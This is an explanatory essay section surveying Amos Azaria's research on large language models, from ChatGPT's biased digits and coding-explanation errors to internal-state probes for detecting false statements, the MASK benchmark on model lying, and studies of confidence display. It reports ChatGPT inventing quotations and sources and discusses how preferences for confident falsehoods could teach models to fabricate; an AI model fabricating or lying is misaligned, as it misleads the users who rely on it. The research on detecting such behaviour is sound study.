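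The drawback seems to be that some lines of work stop when a student leaves. Spielberg finished his doctorate in 2022, and dblp shows no later paper by Azaria with "criticality" in the title. The research on shared rides lasted longer. Levinger stayed on for a doctorate, Hazon kept collaborating, and a paper on what to tell passengers about a shared ride came out in 2023.

The 2022 position paper called for a general theory of agents that take people's goals into account, with test games for each kind of situation. That would have been a long project, and the next papers Azaria wrote alone were about ChatGPT. This may have had more to do with ChatGPT's release later in 2022 than with his range of interests.

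## The turn to large language models

A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes an answer by repeatedly making a prediction and adding it to the text. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which lets users converse with such a model, at the end of November 2022. Azaria's CV dates his first paper on ChatGPT, the single-author preprint "ChatGPT Usage and Limitations", to the same year, which would put it within about a month of the release. dblp lists eight of his papers from 2023 that involve language models.

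In his CV, Azaria lists natural language processing among his research interests but not language models, and he gives no reason for turning to them. His two longest papers of 2023 on the subject open with how well the models work and how confidently they make mistakes, and don't mention how he came to study them. His earlier work was fairly close to the subject, though. He had already worked with Merav Chkroun on keeping a chatbot safe when many users teach it, and in 2021 he published a survey of conversational agents with Merav Allouch and Rina Azoulay.

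### Human weaknesses in a computer program

The 2022 preprint is mainly about the digits in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT at the time often produced digits that only looked like an answer, rather than computing them as a calculator would. Azaria gave it problems whose results are irrational numbers and counted the digits in its replies. In the decimals of numbers like √2 or π, each digit appears about equally often, as far as anyone has checked. In ChatGPT's replies, some digits were more common than others, and their frequencies correlated very highly with people's favourite numbers. The most frequent digit was 7, which is also the human favourite.

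Azaria (2023) broadened the claim in *ChatGPT: More Human-Like Than Computer-Like, but Not Necessarily in a Good Way*. In several social experiments, ChatGPT responded much more like people than like a fully rational agent, and it showed several cognitive biases known from psychology. He attributes this to its training on human-written text and human feedback. In his doctoral work he had argued that game theory's rational player is a poor model of people, and by his account it was also a poor model of ChatGPT.

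ChatGPT may have something like a human disposition, or it may have reproduced published outcomes, since psychologists have described the best-known experiments and biases in print many times. It is hard to tell which from these tests. New experiments that resemble nothing in the training text would be better evidence. The practical warning about arithmetic holds in either case.

At least one human-like weakness was already smaller in GPT-4. In a 2023 study, Myriam Safrai and Azaria inserted small talk between the sentences of questions from the US medical licensing exam. ChatGPT-3.5's share of correct answers fell from 66.8% to 56.6%, while the small talk did not impair GPT-4. Current assistants can also mostly avoid guessing digits, because they can write and run code when they need an exact number. They can still guess if they answer without running code.

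### A tool for people who can check it

In *ChatGPT is a Remarkable Tool—For Experts* (2023), Azaria, Azoulay and Reches turned from ChatGPT's mistakes to who should use it. They thought it useful in research, programming, teaching and medicine, but worried that its errors come with detailed explanations that sound right. ChatGPT 3.5 invented quotations, sources and Bible verses. Students and patients may miss such errors, which an expert has a chance of noticing.

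Their main experiment concerned a small programming task. They wanted a Python function that takes a list of lists and sorts only those in odd positions. ChatGPT 3.5 rephrased the request in 30 ways, all of them correct, and the researchers entered each version in a separate chat. They then checked four parts of every reply:

| Part of the reply | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| The function itself | 93.3% |
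| The code that calls the function | 96.6% |
| The example output | 43.3% |
| The explanation in words | 60% |

The code was much better than what ChatGPT wrote about it. Beginners are the most likely to judge code by its explanation, so they could reject a correct function because the example output looks wrong, or trust a faulty one because the text sounds sensible. However, this was only one task on one model, and the percentages would probably be different for a harder function.

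The paper also lists logical errors from May 2023. If A entails B, then "not B" entails "not A". ChatGPT got this wrong. GPT-4 got it right, but when the researchers added a third statement, C, to the chain, it responded that more information was needed. The researchers also asked for the chance that Bitcoin would be below $100,000 at some point in the next ten years. It was already below that price, so the answer was practically 100%, but GPT-4 got this wrong. ChatGPT also could not acknowledge a mistake partway through a reply. If the end of an answer contradicted its beginning, its replies tended to obscure the inconsistency.

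Azaria and colleagues recommend working with ChatGPT over several exchanges and verifying its output independently. They suggest, for example, asking the same question several times in different words and comparing the answers. They also say that programmers should test its code, for which they remain responsible, that patients shouldn't substitute ChatGPT for professional medical advice, and that professionals who handle private data must keep it confidential.

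The paper doesn't compare experts with non-experts, so the advice in its title is an inference from the kinds of errors ChatGPT made. The inference is sensible, but non-experts can sometimes check an answer too. Someone who barely knows Python can still run the sorting function on a few lists and see whether it works. The advice is strongest where no such test exists, such as for a diagnosis or a summary of a court ruling.

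The examples are now dated. Many newer models work through intermediate steps before they reply and can drop a wrong line of reasoning along the way, so puzzles of this size are a poor test of them. Many can also search the web, which helps with outdated information and invented references. The three researchers expected the concern in education to shift from wrong answers to the changing role of teachers as the technology improved. But checking still matters when errors become rarer, because people then have less practice in spotting them.

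### Reading truth from inside the model

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tried to build a detector that flags false statements as they appear, which would reduce the expertise users need. They reasoned that a model must have some internal representation of whether a sentence is true, because its truth affects what is likely to come next. For instance, a good continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is that this was a misconception of the past.

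One reason a model may produce a false sentence despite carrying such a trace is that it commits to each word as it goes. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it's hard to finish correctly. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. A model may also start a sentence about a town's population without having the figure, and then it has to guess. Chatbots also usually pick words partly at random, so they sometimes pick an unlikely word that is wrong.

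Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, indicate whether a statement is true. They used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from those numbers. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and fed them one at a time to two models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b. The probe used the 4,096 activations of one layer at the end of each statement to estimate the probability that the statement was true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about the test topic. Its average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for LLAMA2, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it directly gave only 54%.

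Those two averages are for the best of five layers, which the researchers picked using the test results, so they slightly overstate the probe's accuracy. The worst layers gave 64% and 71%. But a control with shuffled labels supports the claim that the probe found something real. For OPT, the probe fit 86.4% of its training data with the correct labels and only 62.5% with random ones.

A simpler detector would use the probability that the model itself assigns to a sentence. Azaria and Mitchell show why this fails with a set of 14 sentences, of which these are four:

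| Sentence | True? | Probability from OPT | Probe's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H2O is water, which is essential for humans | yes | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.90 |
| Humans don't need water | no | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| The Earth is flat | no | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | yes | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.05 |

OPT gives the false sentence about water a probability about 400,000 times higher than it gives the true one, largely because the false sentence is shorter. The probe gets both right, but it fails on "basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player.

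The results were weaker for the intended use, checking what a model itself writes. The researchers let OPT generate 245 factual statements and had three people check them. The probe was 56% to 64% accurate, depending on the layer, and labeled about 70% of the statements true when just under half were. Requiring a higher score to label a statement true raised the accuracy to between 65% and 71%. GPT-4 reached 84.4% on the same statements when the researchers asked it which ones were true. Part of the probe's advantage in 2023 therefore came from OPT being so bad at answering the question. A probe would be most valuable when a model's answers don't match what it has stored, because asking the model is then less help.

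### The objection from negation

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). If a probe detects truth, inserting "not" into a sentence should reverse the probe's output. They trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones, and the probes failed to generalise.

The way Azaria and Mitchell built their data suggests how this can happen. For most topics, they made a false statement by taking a property from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the subject and the property belong together, rather than whether the statement is true. Such a probe would wrongly label "The atomic number of Hydrogen is not 34" as false. The table above includes one negated sentence that the probe classified correctly, but a handful of chosen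 examples can't show which of the two it detects.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue more generally that a probe's high accuracy on a set of simple facts doesn't show that it has found truth, because many other properties, such as being widely believed, go along with truth in such a set. They regard whether language models can have beliefs as an open empirical question and reject several arguments that they can't.

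Later work addressed some of these problems. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes Azaria and Mitchell's approach as a forerunner of simpler, linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations. It also offers an explanation for the failure on negation. Activations separate true from false statements along two directions, one that works for all statements and one that reverses when the statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on statements without negation mixes the two directions, but training on both kinds of statement lets researchers separate them.

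According to a more pessimistic paper, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (October 2025), a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, and much less whether the result is true. If a model wrongly gives a scientist's birthplace as the city where she spent her career, it is drawing on real associations with her name, so its internal states look much like those of correct recall. They look different when the model makes a wild guess about someone it has no information on. If this is right, probes can catch wild guesses but will often miss plausible errors, which readers are least likely to question.

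The word "lying" is also a problem. A liar says something he believes to be false, but Azaria and Mitchell mostly tested sentences they had written themselves, and OPT's own false statements may have been plain mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure lying directly. It treats the answers a model gives consistently across related questions as the model's beliefs, and uses them as the standard for detecting lies. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which makes it more reasonable to talk about their beliefs, though *The MASK Benchmark* notes that people still debate whether the term is appropriate.

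I think the 2023 result is evidence that activations contain information that correlates with truth across topics, which is less than the title claims. Azaria's earlier programs for catching human liars, by text and by voice, had a clearer target because they were built around games where the researchers knew who was trying to deceive.

### Learning from manuals and teaching from textbooks

Azaria also kept working with Mitchell on programs that learn from instructions. In 2023 they and several colleagues published two papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, both with Yue Wu as first author. *Read and Reap the Rewards* uses a language model to extract advice from the manuals of Atari games. A reinforcement learning agent then gets extra reward when it touches objects that the manual describes as good, which speeds up its learning. *SPRING* gives GPT-4 the academic paper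 that introduced the survival game Crafter, and has it answer a series of questions before each move. Without any training on the game, it outperformed reinforcement learning agents that had practised for a million steps. Both systems took their instructions from documents written for people, whereas LIA, the email assistant from Carnegie Mellon, had needed a user to explain each new task step by step.

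Mitchell, Azaria and two colleagues later built Ruffle&Riley, a tutoring system that a language model generates from a lesson text. The learner explains the material to a chatbot playing a student, while a second chatbot plays the professor. In their user studies, the conversations took longer than reading the text, but the researchers found no significant difference in short-term learning.

### How people respond to falsehoods and confidence scores

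In the lie-detection paper, Azaria and Mitchell planned an experiment in which some people would use an ordinary chatbot and others one that marks doubtful statements. They hoped that people would trust the second one more. Diana Bar-Or Nirman, Ariel Weizman and Azaria studied a related question with 300 participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024). They found that 61% preferred replies in which false statements were unmarked, and 69% preferred a confident falsehood to an admission that the model didn't know. Developers use people's preferences to train models, so preferences like these could teach the models to make things up.

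*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), by Avraham Rahimov, Orel Zamler and Azaria, defends Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. An off-the-shelf language model passed a simple version but failed a stricter one. The researchers propose longer conversations, experienced judges and a direct comparison between a human and a machine.

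In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), Elon Ezra, Weizman and Azaria asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to answer it. The models generally did badly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently better. A chatbot would need to be able to predict its own weak spots to warn users about them.

Even if a system could estimate its own reliability, people would still need to use the estimate well. Meir Nizri, Azaria, Chirag Gupta and Noam Hazon examined this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (August 2025), Azaria's most recent paper in dblp as of March 2026. The study is about classifiers in general, not specifically language models. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it's right. If it reports a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70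 of them.

Engineers often recommend calibration to make predictions more trustworthy. Nizri and his co-authors ran an experiment in which non-experts saw a model's predictions and made decisions. They measured how much participants said they trusted the model and how closely their decisions followed its predictions. In addition to calibration, they tried a correction based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people handle risk. According to this theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

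With the curve that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 for gains, people treat a 90% chance roughly as if it were 71%, and a 10% chance as if it were 19%. To get people to act as they should on a 90% chance, a system would have to display about 99%. For a 10% chance, it would have to display about 3%. (These figures are calculated from the 1992 curve to illustrate the idea, and are not results of the experiment.)

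The correction from prospect theory was crucial for bringing people's decisions closer to the model's predictions; calibration alone was not enough. Yet the method made no difference to how much people said they trusted the model, which is a reason to be careful with studies that rely on questionnaires alone.

When the system shows 99% after calculating 90%, the displayed number is no longer calibrated, and it misinforms users who take it literally. One can defend this as a translation into the scale people use. But it wouldn't suit someone who reads probabilities correctly, such as a professional who combines the figure with other evidence. It helps other users only if following the model more closely leads them to better decisions.
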